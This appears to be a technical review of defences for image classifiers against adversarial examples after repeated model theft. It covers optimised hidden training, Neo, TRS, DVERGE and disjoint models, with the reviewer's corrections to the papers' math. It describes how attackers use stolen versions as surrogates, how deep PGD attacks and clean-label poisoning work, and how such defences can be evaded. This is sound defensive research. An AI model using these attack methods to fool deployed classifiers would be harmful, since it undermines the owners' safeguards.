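$$\mathcal{AR}_i = \{(x,y)\in\mathcal{X}_- \mid \mathcal{M}_i(x,y)=+\}$$

This region contains every attack that could work on that version, with no limit on perturbation size. For the original boundary x = 0, it is the strip from x = 0 to x = 0.1, which has an area of 0.1 × 60 = 6.

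An attack transfers from version 1 to version 2 if it lies in both regions. With S for area, directional transferability is

$$\mathcal{AT}(\mathcal{M}_1\to\mathcal{M}_2)=\frac{S(\mathcal{AR}_1\cap\mathcal{AR}_2)}{S(\mathcal{AR}_1)}$$

An attacker with several leaked versions can use any point in any of their regions, so compound transferability uses the union of those regions:

$$\mathcal{AT}\left(\{\mathcal{M}_j\}_{j=1}^{i-1}\to\mathcal{M}_i\right)=\frac{S\left(\mathcal{AR}_i\cap\bigcup_{j<i}\mathcal{AR}_j\right)}{S\left(\bigcup_{j<i}\mathcal{AR}_j\right)}$$

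### When two versions share no attacks

By Theorem V.4, no attack transfers between two versions if their boundaries have slopes of opposite sign and cross to the right of x = δ. All minus points lie to the left of x = δ, where the falling line is above the rising one. The version with the falling line mislabels only minus points above that line, and the other version only those below the rising line. No point can be both above the upper line and below the lower one, so the two versions never mislabel the same minus point.

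An owner who picks hidden points at random will often fail to meet these conditions. Two random points fall on the same side of the x-axis half the time, which gives slopes of the same sign. With three versions, at least two always have slopes of the same sign.

Putting the hidden points on opposite sides of the axis is also not enough to keep most attacks from transferring. Hidden points at (0, 20) and (0, −20) give mirror-image boundaries, but both cross the axis at −47.5, far inside the minus region. Each version mislabels an area of about 2,849, and 2,669 of that is shared, so 94% of attacks transfer. The crossing stays close to the origin only when the hidden points are near the right-hand edge of the permitted area.

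No hidden point labelled "plus" can satisfy the theorem's second condition. An SVM boundary is equally far from the nearest plus and minus training points, so it cannot be closer to the plus disc than to the minus disc. A line that crosses the x-axis to the right of the origin would be closer to the plus disc, so every achievable boundary crosses the axis at or to the left of the origin, and two with opposite slopes always meet at x ≤ 0. Ding and colleagues overlook this. A line from their worked example, y = 7(x − 0.1), fails the test in their appendix for whether a hidden point can produce a given line.

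The mistake hardly matters with two versions. Hidden points near (94.9, −28.6) and (94.9, 28.6) give the lines y = 7x and y = −7x. Each attackable region has an area of 64.4, and the two regions overlap in an area of 0.07, so only 0.1% of attacks transfer.

### A longer sequence

Theorem V.6 concerns longer sequences. It states that an owner can build N versions whose compound transferability never exceeds a bound α_N, which grows with N. Ding and colleagues prove this by construction, with c = 100, y_lim = 30, δ = 0.1 and slopes of 7 and −7:

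1. Version 1 has the boundary y = 7(x − 0.1) and version 2 has its mirror image, y = −7(x − 0.1). Their regions do not overlap.
2. Version 3 has a line parallel to version 1's but lower, which makes its attackable region smaller. Version 4 is the mirror image of version 3.
3. Later pairs shift further in the same way, in equal steps, up to a total of 12 units.

For a boundary y = kx − b, the area of the attackable region is

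$$S(\mathcal{AR})=\frac{(y_{\lim}-k\delta-b)^2}{2k}+\delta\left(y_{\lim}-b+\frac{k\delta}{2}\right)$$

The first term is the triangle to the left of x = −δ, and the second is the part of the strip between 0 and δ that lies below the line. Version 1's boundary is y = 7x − 0.7, so b is 0.7 and the area is 28.6²/14 + 0.1 × 29.65 = 61.39. The same 0.7 must be added to every later shift. If N = 4, version 3 moves down by the full 12 units, so b is 12.7 and the area is 21.4. (Using b = 12 would give a bound of 0.19 instead of 0.17.)

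From version 3 on, every region lies inside that of version 1 or version 2. The total area covered by the leaked regions therefore stays at 2 × 61.39 = 122.8, and the bound is version 3's area divided by 122.8.

| Planned versions, N | Step between pairs | Area of version 3's region | Bound α_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 21.4 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 6 | 38.8 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 4 | 45.8 | 0.37 |
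| 10 | 3 | 49.5 | 0.40 |

These values match the paper's appendix. The table in its main text gives 0.37 for N = 6 and 0.40 for N = 8, apparently because someone skipped the value for N = 6 and entered the next two one place early.

The main text and the appendix disagree on two other points. According to the main text, the attackable regions grow along the sequence. In the appendix they shrink, so transferability is highest for versions 3 and 4 and then falls. With N = 8, it is 0.37 for versions 3 and 4, 0.26 for versions 5 and 6, and 0.17 for versions 7 and 8.

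Each step has size 12/(⌈N/2⌉ − 1), so the owner has to choose N before placing version 3, although the main text also says that the owner need not know N in advance.

The feasibility problem is more serious here than with two versions, because the construction moves the boundaries further to the right, which plus-labelled hidden points cannot do. The owner could instead start on the left and move toward the origin. Suppose versions 1 and 2 use y = 7x + 12 and its mirror image, and versions 3 and 4 use y = 7x and its mirror image. Then 16% of attacks transfer to version 2 and 28% to each of versions 3 and 4. The approach still works, but for four versions and the same step of 12, the bound is 0.28 instead of 0.17.

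### Why the ratio understates the danger

The ratio is low partly because the first two versions are so easy to attack. The original boundary x = 0 has an attackable area of only 6, about a tenth of version 1's. If the owner had kept that boundary, the thief could choose attacks only from that area, though all of them would transfer. With N = 4, transferability is 17%, but a thief who holds versions 1 and 2 can choose from an area of 21.4 that fools version 3, which is more than three times as large.

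The ratio also depends on the attacker picking points evenly from the old regions. Half of these points come from version 2's region, where none works on version 3, and 35% of the rest succeed, so 17% succeed overall. A sensible attacker would pick points deep inside the old regions. Version 3's line is 1.7 units from version 1's, measured at a right angle, so any point more than 1.7 units inside version 1's region also fools version 3. The minus point (−0.1, −30) fools every odd-numbered version in the sequence and (−0.1, 30) fools every even-numbered one, so an attacker who sends both will always succeed with one of them.

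If the owner redeployed the stolen version 3 as version 5, the compound transferability would again be 0.17, because the formula compares version 3's region with the whole union. But the thief already has version 3, so a direct attack on it would certainly succeed. An owner should therefore also check the transferability from each leaked version separately, which would be 100% from version 3 in this case.

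Real attack methods do aim deep. PGD, for example, keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed.

In the linear example, moving a point further past version 1's boundary eventually changes its true class, which protects the owner in a way that would rarely apply to images. The boundaries of versions 1 and 2 have slopes of 7 and −7, so they meet at an angle of only 16 degrees, although Ding and colleagues describe them as approximately orthogonal. The cosine between the two versions' gradients is 0.96, so by the first-order argument nearly all of an attack's effect should transfer. Suppose an attacker moves a point from (−100, 0) straight toward version 1's boundary. The point crosses that boundary after 99.1 units and version 2's after 103.2, at x = 2.2. Its true class there is plus, so it no longer counts as an attack. With a photograph of a ship, making the change 4% larger would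 usually still leave a picture of a ship.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far past a boundary an attacker has to go. On handwritten digits, an attack had to move an image by 1.64 units on average to fool the first neural network, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 units from the first's in that direction. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63 units. The attacks could move an image by up to 5 units, easily enough to cross both boundaries.

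### How many versions could resist completely

The area definitions also give an exact condition for complete resistance. No attack on any leaked version works on the new one if the new region is disjoint from all the old ones:

$$\mathcal{AR}_{i+1}\cap\bigcup_{j\le i}\mathcal{AR}_j=\varnothing$$

If the versions' regions are disjoint and each takes up a fraction v of the space, at most 1/v versions can exist. With v = 1%, the maximum is 100.

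This limit can be far too high. The part of the plane from x = −101 to x = 101, which just contains both training discs, has an area of 12,120. A region of 61.39 takes up 0.5% of it, so there is room for 197 versions. Yet with plus-labelled hidden points, at most two versions can be even nearly disjoint, because straight boundaries trained on this data mislabel some of the same points. Every rising boundary that crosses the axis at or left of the origin mislabels the whole lower half of the strip from 0 to 0.1. Every falling one mislabels the upper half, and a vertical one mislabels the entire strip. A third version therefore always shares an area of at least 3 with an earlier one.

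The same is probably true of real classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues note that adversarial examples occupy a negligible fraction of the input space. If the fraction were one in a million, there would be room for a million versions with no adversarial examples in common. But attacks transfer easily between independently trained models, which would be very unlikely if each model's adversarial examples lay in a random part of the space. The models must share adversarial examples because they learn similar features from the task.

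One of Tramèr and colleagues' experiments used no model at all to compute the attack. They took images of the digits 3 and 7, averaged each class, and shifted every test image a fixed distance from its own class's average toward the other's. The digits stayed legible, but accuracy fell sharply:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
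| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Every linear or quadratic model the researchers found that did not rely on the difference between the averages had low accuracy. An owner who wants an accurate linear version for this task must therefore accept a weakness shared by all the other accurate linear versions. The convolutional network held up much better, so the limit is less strict for more flexible models.

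Tramèr and colleagues also searched for perpendicular directions in which a small change would fool a network. For one fully connected network they found 44 on average, and 25 of these also fooled a second network. The images have 784 pixel values, so two unrelated sets of 44 directions would almost certainly have none in common. However, the method builds all the directions around a single gradient, so they are not 44 separate weaknesses and the evidence is weaker than the count suggests. For two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 directions transferred.

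Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose a mechanism that could make networks share weaknesses. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features cannot all be perpendicular. An attacker can change several irrelevant features slightly so that their side effects on the relevant one add up. Correlations in the training data influence how the network arranges its features, so models trained on similar data tend to have similar side effects. In small networks trained on artificial data, the share of attacks on one model that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98% as the two models' arrangements became more alike. The number of dimensions alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well a replacement will resist attacks.

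Two accurate models can have different weaknesses if there are two separate ways to get the answer right. Tramèr and colleagues created such a task by adding a pattern to two central pixels of each digit. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model could use this pattern but a linear one could not. Without the pattern, over 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. With it, the attack that fooled each model did not transfer to the other, although an attacker could fool both by combining the two attacks.

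The number of completely resistant versions therefore depends on how many non-overlapping sets of features are each good enough for the task. Hidden data does not increase this number, because it gives each version something extra to learn but leaves the original features as useful as before.

An owner can accept slightly lower accuracy to get a wider choice of versions. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study the set of all models whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best, typically a drop of 1% to 3% in accuracy. They propose that an owner whose model is attacked should switch to another model in this set. In their experiments with small decision trees on criminal-justice data, more diverse collections of models resisted attacks better but also let an attacker reconstruct the training data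 more accurately. If the same holds for stolen versions, making versions differ more would give a repeat thief more information about the training data, which the thief could use to train models similar to the next version.

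## Choosing each new version against the leaked ones

Neo draws its hidden images at random and relies on a filter to catch the attacks that transfer. Ding and colleagues instead choose hidden data for its effect on the network, train many more versions than they need, and deploy the one that best resists attacks computed on the leaked versions. This method, which they call *optimised hidden training*, works without a filter, though an owner can add one.

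The owner first decides which classes to protect, meaning the labels an attacker is likely to want. Only these classes receive hidden data. A moderation service may have just one such label, "permitted", while an insurer's classifier may have several diagnoses worth faking.

### Making the hidden data

The method relies on a network's *features*, the list of numbers that the network computes for an input shortly before it picks a label. The owner makes each candidate version in five steps:

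1. Train an original model on the task data alone. This model serves only to measure features.
2. Compute the features of ordinary test images, find the average for each class, and look for images at the edge of a class, far from its average.
3. Multiply the features of one such image by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5. If the result is far enough from the class average, it becomes the candidate's feature point, h.
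4. Generate 2,000 images with a GAN and alter each one until the original model's features for it are very close to h.
5. Add some of these images to the protected class, equal to 20% of the class's own training data, and train a new network from scratch.

Suppose the original model had only two features, with a class average of (4, 1) and an edge image at (6, 3). Multiplying the edge image's features by 1.3 moves it to (7.8, 3.9) and increases its distance from the average from 2.8 to 4.8. The gap matters because the network would learn wrong labels from hidden images that overlapped with real ones. But if the factor is too large, there may be no image with the required features.

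Step 4 uses a technique from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how to sabotage a classifier through its training data. The saboteur alters a training image imperceptibly so that its features match those of a different image. Ding and colleagues run the same kind of search for up to 100 steps, but let the image change as much as necessary because it doesn't have to deceive anyone.

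A CIFAR10 class has 5,000 training images, so 20% is 1,000 hidden images. Shares of 10% and 30% led to the same conclusions.

### Why one feature point, and why distance is a poor guide

Ding and colleagues give two reasons for using a single feature point per protected class. Hidden images at one point all push the decision boundary in the same direction, whereas the effects of images at several points might partly cancel out. A single point also gives the network less irrelevant material to learn, which helps it stay accurate. They support the first reason with illustrations of decision boundaries, but do not compare attack success between one point and several.

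Choosing feature points that are far apart doesn't reliably produce different versions. Ding and colleagues tried three measures of distance, and none correlated meaningfully with transfer or accuracy. The linear case suggests why. Hidden points at (0, 20) and (0, −20) are 40 units apart, and 94% of attacks transfer between the resulting versions. Points at (98, 15) and (98, −15) are 30 units apart, but only 0.5% of attacks transfer, because the boundaries cross at the origin instead of deep inside the minus region. Transfer depends on where the boundaries end up, and nobody knows how to predict that for a deep network without training it.

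Comparing finished models is more informative. Hsu and colleagues give a simple inequality:

$$\left|E(f)-E(\hat f)\right| \le H(f,\hat f)$$

When an attacker alters inputs to fool the old model, the replacement can lower the error rate on those inputs by at most the share on which the two models disagree. If they agree on 95% of the altered inputs, the error rate can fall by at most 5 percentage points. In experiments with small decision trees, the researchers used disagreement on ordinary inputs as a stand-in for disagreement on altered ones. Its rank correlation with resistance to attack was above 0.7 on four of six datasets.

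### Picking the next version from a pool

Ding and colleagues test the candidates directly instead of using such stand-ins. They train 50 candidates, each with its own feature point, then compute group-based PGD attacks on the leaked versions and deploy the candidate on which the fewest attacks succeed.

This is a greedy search because it makes the best choice for the current leak without accounting for later leaks. A larger pool helps, but with diminishing returns. If attack success rates across the candidates followed a normal distribution, the best of 50 candidates would be about 2.25 standard deviations below the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

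### Results for eight versions

The experiments covered three image tasks, with one protected class by default and a sequence of eight versions for each task.

| | CIFAR10 | Skin lesions | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 7 | 1,283 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 8,912 | 587,137 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 |
| PGD budget | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy of original model | 92.1% | 88.7% | 98.9% |
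| Average accuracy of the 50 candidates | 91.4% | 90.5% | 98.6% |
| Average transfer between pairs of versions | 19% | 13% | 2% |

Accuracy on skin lesions rose, probably because the hidden images made a small dataset more varied.

Ding and colleagues tested group-based attacks by sending each new version 1,000 attacks that had already fooled at least one leaked version. They also tested the "cautious" attacker, who sends only attacks that fool every leaked version. They then repeated both tests with Neo's filter in place. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR10.

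| Version attacked | Leaked versions | Ordinary attacker | Cautious attacker | Ordinary, with filter | Cautious, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 2 | 26% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 3 | 35% | 36% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 4 | 51% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| 6 | 5 | 61% | 66% | 25% | 25% |
| 7 | 6 | 71% | 77% | 25% | 27% |
| 8 | 7 | 75% | 84% | 22% | 28% |

On CIFAR10, the group-based attack succeeds against version 8 75.2% of the time, or 22.5% with the filter. An owner who tested only pairs of versions would see an average transfer of 19% and might think version 8 safer than it is. Seven separate attacks, one computed on each leaked version, would succeed at least once 77% of the time if each had an independent 19% chance. The group-based attack does about as well with a single input when there is no filter. Low pairwise transfer may even help the attacker, because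 it makes the seven leaked versions a varied set of surrogates.

The success rate also rises faster than the logarithmic law of Liu and colleagues suggests. Under that law, each doubling of the number of surrogates adds the same amount. In this experiment, going from one leaked version to two added 19 percentage points, and going from two to four added 25. This is likely because the greedy search is most effective at the start, when the new version has to differ from only one other.

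Shan and colleagues use a 20% limit to count recoveries. By that measure, optimised hidden training on CIFAR10 recovers from one leak without a filter and from four with the filter, though the fourth is right at the limit.

After one leak, the result is still a large improvement on Neo, which let through an average of 86.6% of attacks without its filter. Optimised hidden training lets through 7% of attacks on CIFAR10 without rejecting any legitimate inputs. An owner who expects few thefts and cannot tolerate false alarms might prefer this method.

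### Comparison with other ways of making versions

Ding and colleagues compared their method, optimised hidden training, with four others on CIFAR10: new random seeds, a new order of training examples, Neo's random hidden data, and TRS, which trains a fixed set of models together so that fewer attacks transfer between them. Group-based attacks succeeded least often against optimised hidden training. This was also true when the attacker used CW or EAD instead of PGD, and when the owner used a different network, VGG-16. New seeds did poorly, which agrees with a later test on Gmail's file-type classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found that attacks on that classifier still transferred to a model with a new seed, and that they transferred better when the attacker trained more surrogates.

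With random hidden data, attacks on version 8 succeeded 99.93% of the time without the filter and 56.14% with it. The 56.14% figure is hard to reconcile with the original tests of Neo. Shan and colleagues reported an average of 7.1 recoveries for the same task and attack, so at most about 20% of attacks succeeded after seven leaks. A different filter setting might explain part of the gap, but Ding and colleagues do not state their false positive rate, so an owner also cannot tell how many legitimate inputs the filter would reject to bring 75.2% down to 22.5%.

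The comparison with random hidden data changes two things, because optimised hidden training both concentrates the hidden images at one point and picks the best of 50 candidates. Picking the best of 50 models that differ only in their seeds would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't report one. It does describe how varied the pool was. Ding and colleagues took one CIFAR10 candidate and measured how often attacks on it transferred to each of the other 49. The rate was below 20% for 25 of them, below 30% for 45 and below 40% for all 49. This suggests that the hidden data matters more than the selection. However, they had picked that candidate because attacks on it transferred poorly on average, so the pool may be less varied than these figures suggest.

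### Reasons to expect worse results in practice

The owner in these experiments selects candidates using PGD attacks on test images, and the main results come from the same kind of attack on the same task. Luck in the selection should matter little. With 1,000 attacks and a true success rate of 25%, the best of 50 equally good candidates would look only about 3 percentage points better than it is. The larger risk is that the chosen version resists this attack but not others.

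*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of this. It examined an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on attacks made in a single gradient step. The classifier had only learned to make its own gradient misleading, which made it seem to resist such attacks. Single-step attacks computed on the classifier itself produced an error rate of 26.6%, while those computed on an ordinary network trained independently of it produced 36.3%.

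The CW and EAD tests are a partial check, but both methods transferred less well than PGD. The group-based attack is also older, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, and newer methods use several surrogates more effectively. For example, the attack in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) picks a different random subset of surrogates at each step, which adds variety without adding computation.

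Apart from the cautious attacker, the experiments include no attacker who adapts to the defence, although Shan and colleagues had tested Neo against attackers who knew how it worked. A thief who knows about optimised hidden training could use a stolen version and a small dataset to train imitation candidates, then add these to the surrogates. Ding and colleagues argue that the pool is varied enough to stop an attacker from predicting the replacement, but the attacker only needs surrogates that resemble the replacement.

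Protecting three classes instead of one raised the attack success rate against version 8 from 75.2% to 85.8% without the filter, and from 22.5% to 27.0% with it. The greedy search does not test for attacks aimed at unprotected classes, and the paper gives no success rates for them. This omission is acceptable for a moderation service with one label worth attacking, but less so for a diagnostic classifier.

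Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory covers only linear classifiers, and that training a pool takes a lot of computation for large models or when an owner wants to protect many classes. Because of that computation, they did not test the method on ImageNet or other large datasets.

### What the pool costs

The following times are for one Titan RTX graphics card. Each is the published time per epoch (one pass through the training data) multiplied by the number of epochs, plus the time to make hidden data for one protected class.

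| | CIFAR10 | Skin lesions | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 12 minutes | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |
| One candidate | 13 minutes | 69 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Pool of 50 candidates | 11 hours | 58 hours | 34 hours |
| Choosing the next version | under 6 minutes | under 15 minutes | under 15 minutes |

Training eight TRS models took more than 100 minutes per epoch on CIFAR10, compared with 29 minutes for all 50 candidates. On the other two tasks, TRS took more than 16 hours per epoch and did not converge.

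Protecting every class would make the candidate pool take longer to build. For CIFAR10, generating hidden data for all ten classes would take about 12 minutes per candidate, roughly doubling the total time. For the 1,283 face classes, generating 2,000 hidden images per class would take 62 hours per candidate. But an average face class has only about 460 training images, so it needs about 92 hidden ones. Generating just those would cut the time to about 3 hours per candidate, or six days for the pool.

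### Training replacements before or after a leak

Training spare versions in advance lets an owner avoid a gap in safe service after a leak. Without spares, the owner of the skin-lesion classifier would need 58 hours on one card to train and compare 50 candidates. Training a single candidate would take about an hour but leave the owner no choice of versions.

Once a pool of candidates is ready, choosing a replacement takes minutes. The owner can avoid this delay by assuming that the version in service will leak next and choosing its successor in advance. Ding and colleagues favour training models in advance, especially large ones that are slow to train. The owner can always add candidates with new feature points, so the pool does not limit the number of successive versions.

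Waiting would not produce better candidates either, because the feature points come from the original model and ordinary test images. The leaked versions affect only the final choice.

The main argument for waiting is the compute needed to train a full pool. Fifty training runs are manageable for a small image classifier but not for a model that takes a week to train on a cluster. A thief who steals a full pool also gains more than one who steals one or two spares, because the pool contains every possible successor.

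### Later work and untested alternatives

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to extend optimised hidden training directly. The closest is the proposal by Hsu and colleagues to switch between near-optimal models. Ordinary development already produces many such models, so developers would not need to train a special pool.

Hsu and colleagues chose up to ten decision trees that differed as much as possible, then searched exhaustively for changes that would fool all the chosen trees at once. The attacks became weaker as the number of trees grew. This doesn't contradict the results in the table for CIFAR10, because the experiment measured success on the trees that the attacker already held, not on an unseen replacement. It therefore doesn't show how well the next version would resist attack. Hsu and colleagues note that nobody knows an efficient way to attack several trees at once, whereas an attacker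 on neural networks can simply average the gradients.

An owner could train a version to resist the old attacks instead of picking one that happens to resist them. Ensemble adversarial training, introduced by Tramèr and colleagues, adds attacks computed on other, fixed models to the training data. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trains a classifier specifically against transfer attacks from public models. On ImageNet, this classifier labeled 62% of images correctly under the strongest such attack, compared with 36% for the best model with ordinary adversarial training, and lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images. The leaked versions would be natural substitutes for the public models, since the owner has exact copies of them. Ding and colleagues did not include this approach in their comparison, and it may well be the most important omission.

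Such training may help attackers if the new version then leaks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares 36 network architectures and finds that attacks made using adversarially trained models transfer better than those made using ordinary models. The same may not be true of models trained only on transferred attacks, but an owner who expects repeated thefts should test whether it is.

In *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) train a network to guess at random on a plain image and to classify it correctly once the owner adds a fixed secret pattern. Removing the pattern is then the quickest way to raise the network's loss, and changes computed on another model will usually point in a different direction. An owner could give each version a new pattern, although a thief who steals a version would presumably get its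 pattern too. Yu and colleagues studied single models, so it is unclear whether an attacker with several stolen versions could find changes that work regardless of the pattern.

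## Training models to have different weaknesses

Optimised hidden training builds its candidates separately and keeps the one that best resists attacks on the leaked versions. Several methods from 2019 to 2021 instead train a set of models together and penalise similarities that let an attack on one model work on another. These methods were mostly meant for an *ensemble*, a group of models that answers each query jointly, usually by averaging probabilities, so that an attacker has to fool several members with one input. An owner who needs replacements could train such a set and deploy its members one at a time.

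### Separating the gradients

Under the first-order explanation of transfer, training the models to have perpendicular input gradients should make attacks transfer less. An early method, GAL, tried this by lowering the cosine between the gradients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, tested GAL on three CIFAR10 networks and found that more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of them.

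*TRS* (2021) explains why perpendicular gradients are not enough. If the gradients change direction quickly from one input to the next, two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere while their decision boundaries stay close together, like two fine zigzags along the same path. TRS therefore also makes the models smooth. A model is β-smooth if its gradients at any two inputs differ by at most β times the distance between those inputs.

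For a targeted attack of Euclidean length at most ε, the probability of fooling both models is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ξ is each model's average loss on ordinary inputs, ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's label before the attack, B is the greatest length of any gradient, and S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input.

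The square root arises because the best compromise between two different gradients is the direction halfway between them. The cosine of half the angle between the gradients is √((1+S)/2), or 0.71 when they are perpendicular. An attacker who holds both models can therefore still get 71% of the white-box effect on each. An attacker who holds only the leaked model would do worse.

Suppose ξ_F + ξ_G = 0.1, ℓ_min = 4.2 and εB = 2 (made-up numbers).

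| Highest cosine, S | βε² | Upper bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 54% |

Perpendicular gradients lower the bound a lot, but most of the benefit disappears if the models are less smooth.

The bound applies only if the denominator is positive. With perpendicular gradients, this requires εB to be less than 59% of ℓ_min, so the attack must be unable to remove more than 59% of the loss on the attacker's label. Over 97% of the PGD attacks that Shan and colleagues computed removed nearly all of that loss. The theorem supports the general idea but gives no guarantee against attacks that strong.

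In training, TRS adds this penalty for each pair of models:

$$\lambda_a\left|\cos(\nabla_x \ell_F,\nabla_x \ell_G)\right|+\lambda_b\max_{\lVert\hat x-x\rVert_\infty\le\delta}\left(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_F\rVert_2+\lVert\nabla_{\hat x}\ell_G\rVert_2\right)$$

The first term uses the absolute value of the cosine because minimising the plain cosine would push the gradients in opposite directions and make the models contradict each other. The second term searches around each training image for the point where the gradients are longest, and shortens them there. Models with short gradients tend to be smooth.

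*TRS* tested CIFAR10 ensembles against white-box PGD with a budget of 0.01. Accuracy was 0.0% for the ensemble trained with the first term alone and 50.5% for the one trained with both terms. But smoothness also makes each model harder to attack directly, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reduced transfer.

Smoothness can also work against the owner. The paper's lower bound on transfer is roughly C − k√(1−S), where S is now the lowest cosine between the gradients. Making the models smoother raises C and reduces k, so it makes transfer more certain if training fails to separate the gradients. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' finding that attacks computed on simpler, more stable surrogates usually transfer better.

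### Separating the fragile features

DVERGE targets the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues blamed for transfer. Training repeats three steps:

1. Take two training images, such as a dog and a ship.
2. Alter the ship slightly until one model's internal features for it resemble that model's features for the dog. A person still sees a ship, but the model now tends to label it "dog".
3. Train each of the other models to label the altered image "ship".

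For model i, the objective is

$$\min_{f_i}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\neq i} L_{f_i}\left(x'_{j}(x,x_s),\,y_s\right)$$

where x′ⱼ is the source image x_s (the ship) after the alteration that makes model j confuse it with x (the dog), and y_s is the source image's correct label. The models take turns, so each one learns to ignore the fragile features that the others currently use. Yang and colleagues first considered rewarding model i for a high loss on the label "dog", but that loss has no upper limit and training could diverge.

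Ordinary adversarial training reduces a model's reliance on all fragile features. DVERGE lets a model keep using some, provided that the other models use different ones. The models lose less accuracy this way because fragile features help to predict the label.

With three CIFAR10 networks trained using DVERGE and a perturbation budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another, even though any wrong label counted as a success. The average between pairs of Ding and colleagues' CIFAR10 versions was 19%, counting only attacks that produced the label the attacker wanted. The networks and attack settings differed, but DVERGE looks like a serious candidate for producing a short series of versions. Neither Chicago paper reports testing it for this purpose.

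The results were less even for larger sets. In one set of five networks, 79% of attacks on the second network fooled the fourth, while 48% of attacks on the fourth fooled the second. Yang and colleagues could not explain this. They had used a larger alteration in step 2 than in their main five-network results, but a larger alteration had reduced transfer between most other pairs. An owner would need to test every pair before relying on such a set.

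An attacker who knows the method can also use it to train surrogate models. Yang and colleagues counted an image as safe only if an ensemble correctly classified all 30 attacked copies of it. A three-network DVERGE ensemble kept 51.0% of images safe against attacks computed on ordinary ensembles, but 23.8% against attacks computed on separate DVERGE ensembles that the attacker had trained.

### Penalising transfer directly

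Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, also began with the angle between gradients, but found that it helped less once they trained more than two models. They therefore added a penalty for transfer itself:

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\max\left(L_i(x+\varepsilon\,\nabla_x L_j,\,y)-L_i(x,y),\,0\right)$$

For each pair, training takes one step along model j's gradient and measures how much this raises model i's loss on the correct label. If the loss goes from 0.1 to 0.9, the penalty is 0.8. If the loss falls, the penalty is zero, so there is no reward for making one model's attacks improve another's answers. A second version of the penalty, for attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately, replaces the sign of the gradient with a smooth, differentiable approximation.

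Both penalties simulate a single attack step, while PGD takes many. A model trained with them might resist the first step without becoming much harder to attack with many steps, as happened with the ImageNet classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

Abdelnabi and Fritz wanted to give users different copies of a classifier. The developer could distribute the copies at random from the start or release them in stages, with a new model released once attackers often succeed against the current one. Staged release is close to the replacement protocol. Random distribution could help with software that runs on customers' devices, where every customer can extract the model. Each user keeps one copy, so this differs from switching models at run time.

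If an owner distributes n models evenly among users and a share t of attacks transfers between any two models, an attack computed on one model works on a share 1/n + (1 − 1/n)t of users. With eight models, that is about 17% of users at 5% transfer and 65% at 60% transfer.

The benefit shrinks if an attacker can collect copies of different models. If eight models are equally common, an attacker who obtains copies at random needs about 22, on average, to get all eight, which is easy if the product is cheap. Abdelnabi and Fritz consider an attacker who holds several models and attacks them together, and one who holds a single model, with or without knowing that others exist.

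### How these sets perform as replacements

Shan and colleagues tested TRS and the disjoint models as replacement series, treating each model in a set as one version. They also tried to improve the disjoint models by giving each version a random combination of architecture and training algorithm. The table shows the average number of breaches each approach could recover from when the attacks used PGD.

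| Task | TRS | Disjoint models | Disjoint, varied architectures | Trapdoors | Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Skin lesions | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Faces | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 7.5 |

An average below 1 means that even the first replacement sometimes failed. Across all three attack methods, TRS averaged at most 0.9, the disjoint models at most 1.8 and the trapdoors at most 1.6. TRS did worse against CW and EAD than against PGD, and so did the disjoint models in nearly every test.

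Varying the architecture improved the result by only about 0.02 breaches on average over the twelve combinations of task and attack, and made it worse on CIFAR10. This is evidence against relying on a change of architecture to stop group-based attacks.

The trapdoor series relies on detecting attacks, so its versions don't need different weaknesses in general. This may be why it did better than the disjoint models on ImageNet, where separating the models is hardest. The series still failed early, because group-based attacks tend to avoid the trapdoors.

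Neo's figures reflect both the diversity of its versions and its filter. Without the filter, an average of 86.6% of attacks succeeded against Neo's next version, far above the 20% limit, so Neo would usually not have recovered from even one leak, whereas the disjoint models often did. Joint training therefore seems to limit the transfer of attacks better than Neo's random hidden data does. Combining the disjoint models with Neo's filter would have been a fairer test, but Shan and colleagues do not report one.

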